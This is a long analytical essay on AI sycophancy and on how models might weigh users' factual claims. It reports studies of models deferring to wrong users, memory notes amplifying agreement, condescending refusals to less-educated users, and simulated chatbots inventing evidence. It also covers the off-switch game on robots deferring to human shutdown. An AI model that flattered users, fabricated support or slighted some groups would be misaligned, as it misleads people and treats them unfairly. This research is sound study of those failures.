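| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
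| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when they had a task. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered, so a request for debating points wouldn't normally qualify. A model can do the task and still correct the premise. When a user asked Claude Fable 5 to write a health notice, it used a more accurate number than the one the user had supplied. A patient who asks which cream to buy is close to giving the model a task, and a model that would question her diagnosis in conversation might accept it when she asks for a shopping list.

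The ranking held up when the researchers changed the judges, but the scores changed. One judge, used alone, scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on tasks than the other did. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid model could also score 0 by ignoring everyone.

A score of 0 is a sensible target here only because the researchers chose questions where users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. The same score would be a flaw in a model talking to a developer about private code.

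### Reliability labels and real reliability

Models clearly respond to information in a prompt about a source's reliability. But when the prompt gives the source's accuracy as 90 percent, the model only has to read the number. A user such as a tenant doesn't come with a stated accuracy rate, so the model would have to estimate one.

Models have some assumptions of their own about sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, and attributed each version to an invented source without saying how accurate the source was. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. A model with that weakness could accept a rumour about winter evictions because it appears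 several times in the search results.

A ranking of institutions puts a government office above a private individual on every subject, even though the individual knows more about her own itch, so it doesn't provide base rates for each domain. The expert labels have a similar problem. Bajaj and Tiganj made every source right half the time, so their experts were no more accurate than the friends. The models couldn't have known this, and trusting experts more is a reasonable default, but the result can't show whether they trust experts the right amount.

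Most of these experiments also give the credential to someone other than the user. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which users' claims to expertise had a negligible effect on seven models of about 7 billion parameters. How a model weighs "a professor says" may therefore be a poor guide to how it weighs "I'm a nurse".

None of these studies varies the domain and users' true reliability together. Mammen and colleagues covered mathematics, law and medicine but decided when each source would be right. Tang and Lin also covered several fields, and found that the expert label made Claude Sonnet 4 change more answers overall but fewer when they left out the contract questions. A label's influence can evidently depend on the domain, but the experiment does not show whether the label had more influence where experts are more reliable.

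A direct test would use real claims whose accuracy somebody has checked, omit reliability figures from the prompt, and compare the model's push with the measured likelihood ratio. For the self-diagnosis kits that McLellan and colleagues reviewed, a positive report should produce a push of about 0.5 for a yeast infection and about 6 for HIV. A Missouri worker's opinion that a firing without a good business reason was illegal should produce almost no push. If the push were about the same in all three cases, the model would be responding to the fact that a user had made a claim rather than to how often such claims are true.

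Asking the model how reliable patients or workers are would not be enough, because its behaviour may not match its answers. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model clearly picked one source but then clearly favoured the other when the two gave conflicting facts.

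## Estimating reliability from a user's profile and history

An assistant that relies on a domain base rate trusts every developer's diagnosis of a bug equally, even though some developers are right far more often than others. If it remembers its users, it could try to estimate how often each of them is right. The calculation is simple, but most users supply too little evidence for it, and today's memory features record what people said but not whether it was true.

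### From a group average to one person

Suppose a fifth of the developers who ask about bugs are experienced and find the cause 85 percent of the time, while the others find it 60 percent of the time. Without other information, a model should estimate a 65 percent chance that a new user is right. If she states her job, this starting estimate changes, and her vocabulary is also evidence. If 60 percent of experienced developers and 20 percent of the others use certain technical terms, using them has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of experience. The table shows how the estimate for one developer changes as more information about her becomes available.

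| What the model learns | Chance she is experienced | Chance her next claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 65% |
| She uses the technical terms | 43% | 71% |
| A test shows that her first claim was wrong | 22% | 65% |
| A test shows that her second claim was right | 28% | 67% |

Her mistake multiplies the odds that she is experienced by 0.15/0.40, which cancels what her vocabulary had added. Her correct claim multiplies them by only 0.85/0.60, because both kinds of developer are usually right. If she is experienced, the model will need an average of about 24 checked claims to go from 20 to 90 percent sure of it.

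Few users will supply that many. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on all kinds of subjects, with totals ranging from 14 to 277. The researchers chose people who already used such tools regularly, so many users probably send fewer. If one message in ten named the cause of a bug, and later events settled one in five of those claims, the assistant would collect fewer than two checked claims every two weeks. Reaching 24 would take about six months, and the resulting record would cover only bugs.

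The checked claims may also be a biased sample, since a model is most likely to check claims it doubts. Suppose a user makes 20 claims and gets 16 right. If the model checks three of the four wrong claims but only two of the 16 right ones, her record will show two correct claims out of five. To avoid this, the model would have to check some claims chosen at random.

### What a useful record contains

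Nobody appears to have tested a running record of users' factual claims. The closest experiment, in *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), concerns promises. It used data from 42 students at a Chinese university who played a game against AI agents. In each round, a student could tell the agent what they planned to do, and then chose whether to cooperate. Eight open models later predicted the choices.

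Students sometimes announced a move they had not yet made in that game, and they kept their word 40 percent of the time. Models that saw only the earlier moves put the chance at 13 percent. When the models also saw the current conversation, their estimate rose to 69 percent. Adding the earlier conversations lowered it only to 60 percent, although the models could then have worked out which promises each student had broken. Adding a list that paired each earlier statement with what the student then did lowered the estimate to 40 percent, the actual rate. The list helped less with students who had already broken their word. Even with it, the models expected these students to cooperate 40 percent of the time, but they did so 29 percent of the time.

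This suggests that a transcript is a poor substitute for a list of claims and outcomes. But a promise differs from a claim of fact, because the speaker decides whether to keep it and may gain by breaking it. The 40 percent figure comes from only 53 rounds, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Students also kept their word more often with an agreeable agent (82 percent) than with an extraverted one (68 percent), so even a person's record with one assistant may not predict their reliability with another.

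### Whether memory makes models agree more

Commercial assistants mostly store short notes about the user, such as "vegetarian" or "works in finance", and add them to later conversations. Several groups have studied whether these notes make models more agreeable, and their findings seem to conflict.

Jain and colleagues had five models give advice on personal disputes, with context drawn from the students' real conversations, and counted the replies that found no fault with the person asking. A profile summarising the student's conversations increased such replies by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout produced more of these replies when given the conversations themselves, but not when given the profile.

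*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user voices a misconception about a question with an accepted answer. The study passed these conversations to three commercial memory systems and then asked the model that question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from its original, correct answer to the user's wrong one.

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral judgments |
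|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes were more harmful than the conversations they came from. Bensal and colleagues attribute this to the step that condenses a conversation, which keeps what the user believed and tends to drop whatever corrected it. Across the models they tested, when the simulated assistant criticised the moral misconception instead of supporting it, the rate barely changed with Mem0 (42 percent, down from 44) but fell from 25 to 16 percent with Zep. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 7 percent.

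*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on factual questions in law and philosophy, each with a user who strongly believed a wrong answer. The user's opinion lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Adding a description of the user's age, job and personality did not systematically lower it further, and one model agreed with the user less often when it had the description.

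In debates, the description made models sound more open to the user's side, while a passage of similar length about Washington, D.C. had no effect. Over ten rounds of argument, though, the one model tested reversed its position significantly more often with the description only when the opponent also filled each rebuttal with personal experience. When people asked for personal advice, models that had the description more often challenged the user's framing of the problem, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

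These results may differ because the profiles were not equally relevant to the questions. Kelley and Riedl assigned descriptions at random, so a user's personality had no connection with the point of law. In Bensal's test, the note contained the misconception that the question was about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied this connection directly by writing claims to suit particular invented users and giving 14 models either that user's profile, someone else's or none. The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile hardly changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It shrank to about 4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the claim.

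So irrelevant facts about a user seem fairly harmless on factual questions, while notes about the user that fit a claim give it extra weight. The comparison isn't perfect, because the claims in Bhattacharjee's paper include moral judgments and users' beliefs about themselves, and the disputes in Jain's have no factual answer.

Giving the user's views extra weight would help if the notes identified users who were right, but the notes contain nothing about accuracy. Memory makes models follow the user more whether the user is right or wrong. When the simulated user in Bensal's experiment was right, the memory systems corrected about 40 percent of the models' wrong answers on science and at least 72 percent of those on moral questions.

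Two other benchmarks report much larger failures. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that stored beliefs led to sycophantic answers in 97 percent of cases for the median of 18 models. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) scored how well models resist false statements connected with a user's profile. GPT-4o mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models gave each word of the notes more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

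Users may not want this much personalization. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions and did not consistently prefer the ones that drew on their stored memories. Automatic graders favoured those answers more often than the users did, so training a model with such graders would push it towards using memory too much.

### Who gets worse answers

Errors in estimating a user's reliability can correlate with the user's education, language or nationality. The early evidence comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described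 someone with little education or limited English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of them.

The users in this experiment made no claims for the models to evaluate. Their backgrounds had no bearing on which answer was correct, but the models still answered worse. A model that behaves like this could not safely use education as a clue to reliability, because education would also affect parts of the answer that shouldn't depend on the user. However, some of the biographies were caricatures written by a language model, which may have exaggerated the effect.

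Later studies find the same kind of problem, usually in a milder form. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told a large Llama model that the user belonged to one of 18 groups, such as teenagers, Hindus or people with a PhD. Its accuracy on the misconceptions test varied by up to 3.8 percentage points between groups. The model's knowledge seemed unaffected, since a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could tell true answers from false ones 86 to 87 percent of the time for every group.

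*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that answers from two open models moved further from a reference text when users said they were Black, but not when they wrote in a Black American dialect. But *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of a user's race, gender and age in their writing shift answers about medicine, law and government benefits. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that stored profiles also change how models reason about emotions, in ways that favour privileged users.

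Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how the fluency of a request affects the answers of 34 open models. They translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English of varying quality. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but weaker vocabulary and organisation in a request led to weaker answers. Each extra point on a four-point scale for any dimension of fluency raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Some of that difference may be unavoidable, since a badly organised request can be harder to understand. But it shows why vocabulary is a risky sign of competence. An experienced developer whose English is poor may not use the terms that earned the developer in the table her extra credit.

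### When accurate statistics can still wrong someone

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who made the argument about gullibility) introduced the term "testimonial injustice" in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where white jurors disbelieve a black defendant. The injustice lies in the prejudice that makes them resist the evidence. Fricker accepts that hearers need generalisations about groups to judge credibility, and that they can legitimately use reliable ones. On her account, using a measured error rate need not be an injustice if the model revises it when new evidence arrives. The lower accuracy that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found looks much more like an injustice, since no evidence about the users could justify it.

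Other philosophers think that a belief about someone can wrong them even when it is based on accurate statistics. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu imagines someone who believes, from sound statistics about race, that a diner will tip badly. Basu argues that this belief wrongs the diner even if it turns out to be true. She thinks we owe it to people not to treat them simply as objects to predict.

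Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020) that the fault lies in what we take for granted. In her example, someone concludes that a man at a school is a janitor because most people there of his ethnicity are janitors. The statistic may make this probable, but because a mistake would harm him, the evidence is not good enough to treat the conclusion as settled.

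Suppose an audit found that patients without a degree are right about their diagnosis 60 percent of the time and patients with one 70 percent. If a model relied on these rates, the 60 in every 100 patients without a degree who are right would get less credit than graduates who are also right. Bolinger's argument would count against a model that dismissed patients without a degree. It has less force against a model that treats 60 percent as a probability and keeps looking for better evidence, since that model has not taken anything for granted. Basu's argument may count against both models, because both still judge each patient by how other people without degrees have done.

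If the model gives too much weight to a patient's wrong diagnosis, she may go home with the wrong medicine, and she is entitled to accuracy too. But this supports using her education only if it adds information that the model couldn't get in a less objectionable way, such as by finding out how she reached her diagnosis.

### Three ways to answer the objection

One reply is to judge the claim and ignore the person. All patients who diagnose their own yeast infection would get the same credit, whatever their education, and anyone who quotes a laboratory result would get more. This removes the comparison between graduates and everybody else. It also seems practical, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced the differences between groups by 77 percent on average by deleting a user's stated identity from a question unless the answer depended on it. Instructing models to ignore identity was less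 dependable and increased the differences in how they handled harmful requests.

The exception in that method matters because the right answer often depends on facts about the person. Whether an eviction is legal depends on where the tenant lives, and advice about medicines can depend on whether the patient is pregnant. A model can use these facts to answer the question without using them to estimate the user's reliability.

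Judging by the claim doesn't remove every inequality. Claims about eviction come mostly from tenants, who are poorer than average, so a low base rate of accuracy for those claims would mainly disadvantage poorer people. A well-informed tenant would still be doubted because of other tenants' mistakes. But a rich person who made the same claim would be doubted just as much, and the tenant could overcome the doubt by quoting the statute, whereas the patient can't quickly acquire a degree.

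Another reply is to judge people only by their own checked record, which answers the complaint about groups. The experiment with promises suggests that models can use such a record if it includes the outcomes. But most users will have hardly any record, so their estimate will stay close to the starting figure, which still depends on the choice of group. The record's accuracy also depends on who checks it. If a model wrongly rejects a user's correction, as ChatGPT did about the capture of Maduro, it would record a correct claim as a mistake.

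Judging a person by their own record may not always be fair. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for months and comes home smelling of wine that someone spilled on him. His partner concludes that he has been drinking. His history makes the conclusion reasonable, but Basu and Schroeder think it wrongs him. The case is persuasive largely because the two are close and he has worked hard to change. A developer whose assistant expects her to be wrong about a line of code has a much weaker complaint, particularly if the assistant is willing to check it.

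The third reply is to let users see and correct what the model assumes about them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked them to write texts such as a dating profile or a gift suggestion. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the person lacked adequate support in those facts. A user who could see the model's assumptions could delete false ones, such as a job she never had, and the effect of admitting a mistake in Bensal's experiment suggests that models would respond to the correction.

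But people can recognise a wrong job title more easily than a wrong reliability score. A tenant who believes the winter rule will think he deserves a higher score, and anyone who wants franker answers has a reason to raise theirs. Showing users the individual claims behind the score would work better, because they could dispute a particular entry and offer evidence, though many would probably never look. Jain and colleagues let their students delete any exchange from the study, and only six of the 38 did.

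Of the three approaches, judging by the claim has the fewest problems and needs the least data. A checked record could also help with someone who uses an assistant daily for one kind of work. Letting users correct their data is worth doing in either case, but it can't make a poor estimate accurate.

### Privacy and being stuck with a bad rating

A company can measure a domain base rate from a sample of conversations without keeping a file on anyone. A per-user estimate requires a lasting record of what each person got wrong about their health, rights and work, which an employer, an insurer or an opponent in a lawsuit might want to see. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation counts automated prediction of a person's "reliability" from personal data as profiling. Users in the EU could demand to see such an estimate and have inaccurate data corrected.

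A company might also hold information about its users that they never gave it. *DAIQ* (2025) examines how models infer a user's demographic characteristics from questions alone. Memories from one part of a user's life can also affect a model's answers about another. In Pulipaka's tests, which again favoured cases where models fail, the median model let irrelevant memories do this 53 percent of the time. Some of the worst cases involved memories of a person's education appearing in answers about health. A user's mistake about tenancy law could likewise affect how much the model later believes her account of her symptoms.

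A bad rating may also become permanent. Suppose a model starts every user as if they had been right three times out of five, updates this after each check, and stops checking a user's claims once the estimate drops below 50 percent. That happens as soon as the mistakes it has found outnumber the correct claims by two. For a user who is right a fraction p of the time, where p is above one half, the chance that this ever happens is

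((1 − p)/p)²

This comes to about 6 percent for someone who is right 80 percent of the time, and 44 percent for someone who is right 60 percent of the time. All these people are right more often than not, but after an unlucky start the model dismisses what they say, so it gets no evidence that they were right and its estimate doesn't change.

Miranda Fricker describes a similar harm among people, which she calls pre-emptive. Prejudice can keep others from asking a person what they know, so that person gets no chance to show their knowledge. A model can cause this kind of harm without prejudice, by following a sensible-looking rule for saving effort.

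Stored notes may also tend to persist. Sun and colleagues ran a trial in which models updated a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. The five models that added inferences fastest removed between 0.4 and 5 percent of their earlier ones. The trial had only two invented users, and it may overstate the problem because the models were instructed to preserve what they had already written.

A company could prevent the worst of this by continuing to check a random share of every user's claims, however low the user's estimate. The estimate for someone who is right 80 percent of the time would eventually recover, though this could take months if the company checks two of their claims a fortnight. Letting old results expire would help people who have learned from their mistakes, but it would discard some of the little evidence the model has.

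## Choosing whether to agree, correct, check or ask

A model needs more than the probability that a user is right to decide how to respond. Suppose a coding agent estimates a 95 percent chance that a developer is right that her function never receives a null. It could accept her claim, search the project for a call that passes one, ask her where the data comes from, or tell her she may be wrong. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the agent could check the claim.

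### When a check is worth making

An agent that would otherwise act on a claim should check it first if

chance that the claim is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose that acting on a false claim about nulls would leave the developer with 60 minutes of debugging, and a search takes one minute. If the claim is 95 percent likely to be true, skipping the search loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so the agent should search. If the claim is 99 percent likely, skipping the search loses only 0.6 minutes on average, so the agent should proceed without searching.

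Similar reasoning applies to claims the agent thinks are false. Suppose the developer blames a function for the bug, the agent thinks there is only a 20 percent chance she is right, and ignoring her if she is right would waste 30 minutes. Ignoring her would then waste 6 minutes on average, so a one-minute check of the function is worthwhile.

The table shows how sure an agent must be before it can skip a check, if a mistake costs 60 minutes.

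| Time the check takes | Skip it if the claim is at least this likely to be true |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| 1 minute | 98.3% |
| 6 minutes | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 67% |

When a check takes three seconds, the agent doesn't need to know the base rate, meaning how often developers are right in that domain. The check would waste time only if developers were wrong less than once in a thousand claims, which is doubtful even without an audit. When a check takes six minutes, the agent needs the base rate, because it should check if developers are right 85 percent of the time and skip the check if they are right 95 percent of the time. A company can measure base rates most easily for claims that are quick to check, but it needs them least for those claims.

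Many checks also miss things. For example, a search of the project's files won't find a null that arrives in a client's data. If a claim is 95 percent likely to be true, a search that catches only half of false claims is still worth a minute's work, because it saves 1.5 minutes on average. But finding nothing raises the claim's probability only to 97.4 percent, and that figure still depends on the 95 percent the agent started with. The agent can therefore do without base rates only when a quick check is also thorough.

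### When the model can't look for itself

A model can't examine a patient who thinks she has a yeast infection, but it can ask about her symptoms or send her to somebody who can test for it.

A question is worth asking if at least one possible answer would change the advice. In the study by Ferris and colleagues, about a third of the women buying an antifungal had a yeast infection and nothing else. A fishy smell suggests bacterial vaginosis instead. Suppose that 15 percent of women with only a yeast infection notice it, compared with 60 percent of the other women. If the patient reports the smell, the chance that she has only a yeast infection falls from 33 to 11 percent, and the model should steer her towards a test instead of the cream. If she reports no smell, the chance rises to just 52 percent, which is too low to give her much confidence in buying the cream.

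Some questions are worth asking even when the user is probably right. The diagnoses in that study included acute salpingitis, which can cause infertility if untreated. If one woman in 100 has something that serious, and missing it is 500 times as bad as buying the wrong cream, then the expected harm of not asking is equal to that of buying the wrong cream five times. Asking about fever and lower abdominal pain takes a few seconds.

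Referral is a greater burden on the patient than a question, since she may lose a day's work and have to wait for the result. But sometimes she can act and check at the same time. Gupta's participants, who had recurrent urinary infections, collected a urine sample and then started their antibiotics without waiting for the laboratory. Their self-diagnoses were usually right, and a delay would have prolonged their symptoms.

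The tenant's claim about winter evictions is in between. The model can look up the law only if it knows where he lives, so his location is the most useful thing to ask for. If he has already named a state with no winter rule, the model should correct him at once, because he could lose his home by relying on the rule. It should also cite the law it is using, so that he can point out a local exception if there is one.

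Answering questions takes users' time, and a model that asked about every claim would exhaust their patience. When a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, the model should usually state its assumption and carry on.

### When agreement looks like a second opinion

If the model simply agrees with a user, the user may take its agreement as independent support and so count their own opinion twice. Suppose a developer is 70 percent sure that a bug is in a particular function, and she thinks the model is four times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. When it agrees, she should become 90 percent sure, by the odds formula. But if the model agreed only because she said so, it would have agreed whether she was right or wrong. The true likelihood ratio is then 1, so she should still be 70 percent sure.

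The error can grow if the conversation continues. She may now state her theory more firmly, and an agent that treats firmness as evidence will then agree more firmly. If the agent writes "this function never receives a null" in a comment, another agent may later count the comment as separate evidence for the claim.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines what happens when a chatbot also supplies examples to match the user's theory. In its model, a user proposes a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot generates examples as if that hypothesis were true, and the user, who thinks the examples come from the real world, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

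Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, and each produces its own typical kind of example 80 percent of the time and the other's kind 20 percent of the time. After one example, users who proposed the first hypothesis will on average be 68 percent confident in it, and users who proposed the second will be 68 percent confident in that one. Half the users are in each group, so average belief in the first hypothesis is (0.68 + 0.32)/2, or 50 percent, exactly where it began. This happens whichever hypothesis is true. The general result is

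average belief in a hypothesis after the example = belief in it before

This result holds because the chance of seeing a particular example, averaged over everything the user might have proposed, equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The group has learned nothing, but individual users become more certain as examples accumulate. This can happen to unbiased, careful users whose only mistake is about where the examples came from.

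Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction by giving 557 people a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Every sequence was meant to fit the real rule, but the chatbots differed in how they chose the sequences.

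| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who guessed "numbers that increase by 2" might see 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot that gave examples fitting their guess. That sequence follows the real rule but doesn't help them find it. The chatbot with no special instructions hindered people about as much as the one told to confirm guesses. A fifth chatbot praised participants enthusiastically, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule, so flattery didn't make the difference.

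The contrast between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot is large and statistically clear, but the one between the confirming and contradicting chatbots is not, at least for finding the rule. More people also dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16 percent, compared with 2 percent for the confirming chatbot), and a number puzzle is very different from a medical question. Still, the experiment suggests how a model should check a claim. An agent that looks for calls that pass proper data to the developer's function will find plenty even if she is wrong, so it has to look for a call that passes a null.

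### Why warnings and true statements don't fully solve it

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate longer conversations about a yes-or-no question. The user starts out 50 percent sure of each answer. In each round she voices an opinion, and her chance of voicing each answer is proportional to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which is right 60 percent of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent evidence. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the wrong answer.

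Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a user who trusts the chatbot, so she needs twelve more reports on the wrong side than on the right one to reach that level of certainty. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations with an always sycophantic chatbot, because she tended to end up believing whichever opinion she voiced first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies made false certainty significantly more common.

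Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because she then estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along and discounted its reports accordingly. But when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, she usually noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot.

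Even with both remedies, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. The warned user was more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer signs for her to detect.

The simulated user learns about the question only from the chatbot. A real developer can run her program and a real tenant can phone a lawyer, so the simulation probably overstates the danger for claims that people can check without the chatbot. Its results are more worrying for claims that people can't check.

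### What agreement does to people

The largest experiments on real users are about personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

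In the live conversations, participants whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. People also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much as one they were told came from a person.

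A quarrel has no correct answer to look up, so these results don't show how agreement affects belief in a factual claim. Cheng and colleagues also compared taking the user's side with disapproving, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. For example, a patient who gets a list of antifungal creams, with nothing about her diagnosis, may well conclude that the model agrees with it.

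Another result fits the double-counting explanation. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. People have more reason to change their minds when they think they have heard from an independent judge. Yet participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots had only repeated the participants' own views.

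### Saying what rests on the user's word

A model can reduce double counting by telling users what its agreement is based on. If it tells a developer "You're right, this function is safe", she can't tell whether it checked the callers or relied on her claim about them. If it hasn't checked, it can say "If no caller passes a null, as you say, this function is safe, but I haven't checked the callers", which shows her that she has gained no new evidence. If it has searched and found 14 calls, none of which passes a null, it can report that, and its agreement should then make her more confident.

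The same distinction helps in written records. If a comment reads "the client says this field is never blank", the next agent knows whose claim it is and whom to ask. A later reader can also notice that three comments all come from a single remark.

None of the experiments on agreement tested this remedy. It should be more useful than the general warning in Chandra's simulation because it identifies the claim that needs checking, but users have to act on it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and let them look things up elsewhere. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on anything about the answer. A warm conversational style also made people agree with wrong answers more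 often.

Noting that a claim is unverified may do little for users who never check. When a mistake would be serious, the model should therefore check the claim itself if it can, or ask the user a question and withhold the step that depends on the claim until they answer.

### Robots that let people overrule them

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, have studied the related problem of when a machine should defer to a person who makes mistakes. Their best-known model is *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017). A robot has a plan but is unsure whether the plan would benefit the person it works for. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off.

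Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 70 percent chance of a benefit of 10 and a 30 percent chance of a harm of 20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person can tell a good plan from a bad one, waiting for their decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because they will allow the benefit and prevent the harm. With a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

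The robot has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot should wait unless the person is wrong more than 46 percent of the time. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that its plan is good, going ahead is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 10 percent of the time. The surer the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be for waiting to be the better choice. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no reason to wait, even if it is mistaken.

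*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders. If the person always knows what is best for them, the robot should obey. If they sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that works out those preferences from all their orders can do better than one that follows each order literally, because it can recognise the occasional mistake. This advantage depends on a good model of the person. The robot does worse when its model leaves out something the person cares about or is wrong about how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should sometimes decline an order but err on the side of obedience.

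This advice doesn't carry over to claims of fact. In both models, the robot is trying to learn what a person wants, and the person is normally the best source on that. A tenant has no such advantage on housing law. Pooling many orders from one person can also average out slips, but pooling their statements won't correct a myth they believe. The robot's own judgment may be faulty in ways it can't detect, which is a separate argument for accepting shutdown even from people who may be mistaken. But that argument is about who should have control, and it gives the robot no reason to believe what people tell it.

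The value of waiting does carry over. The robot waits because it may learn something from the person's decision. Asking a user a question serves the same purpose, and is useful only if the answer adds information. Asking the developer "Are you sure?" will mostly get her to repeat herself, while asking "Does this field ever arrive blank from the client?" could remind her of a case she had forgotten.

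### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and they treat trust in users differently. OpenAI introduced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models following the Spec should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. That supports telling a user which claims the model hasn't checked.

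A new part of the Spec, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations and stored memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. Users have authority on those matters, but not on questions of fact.

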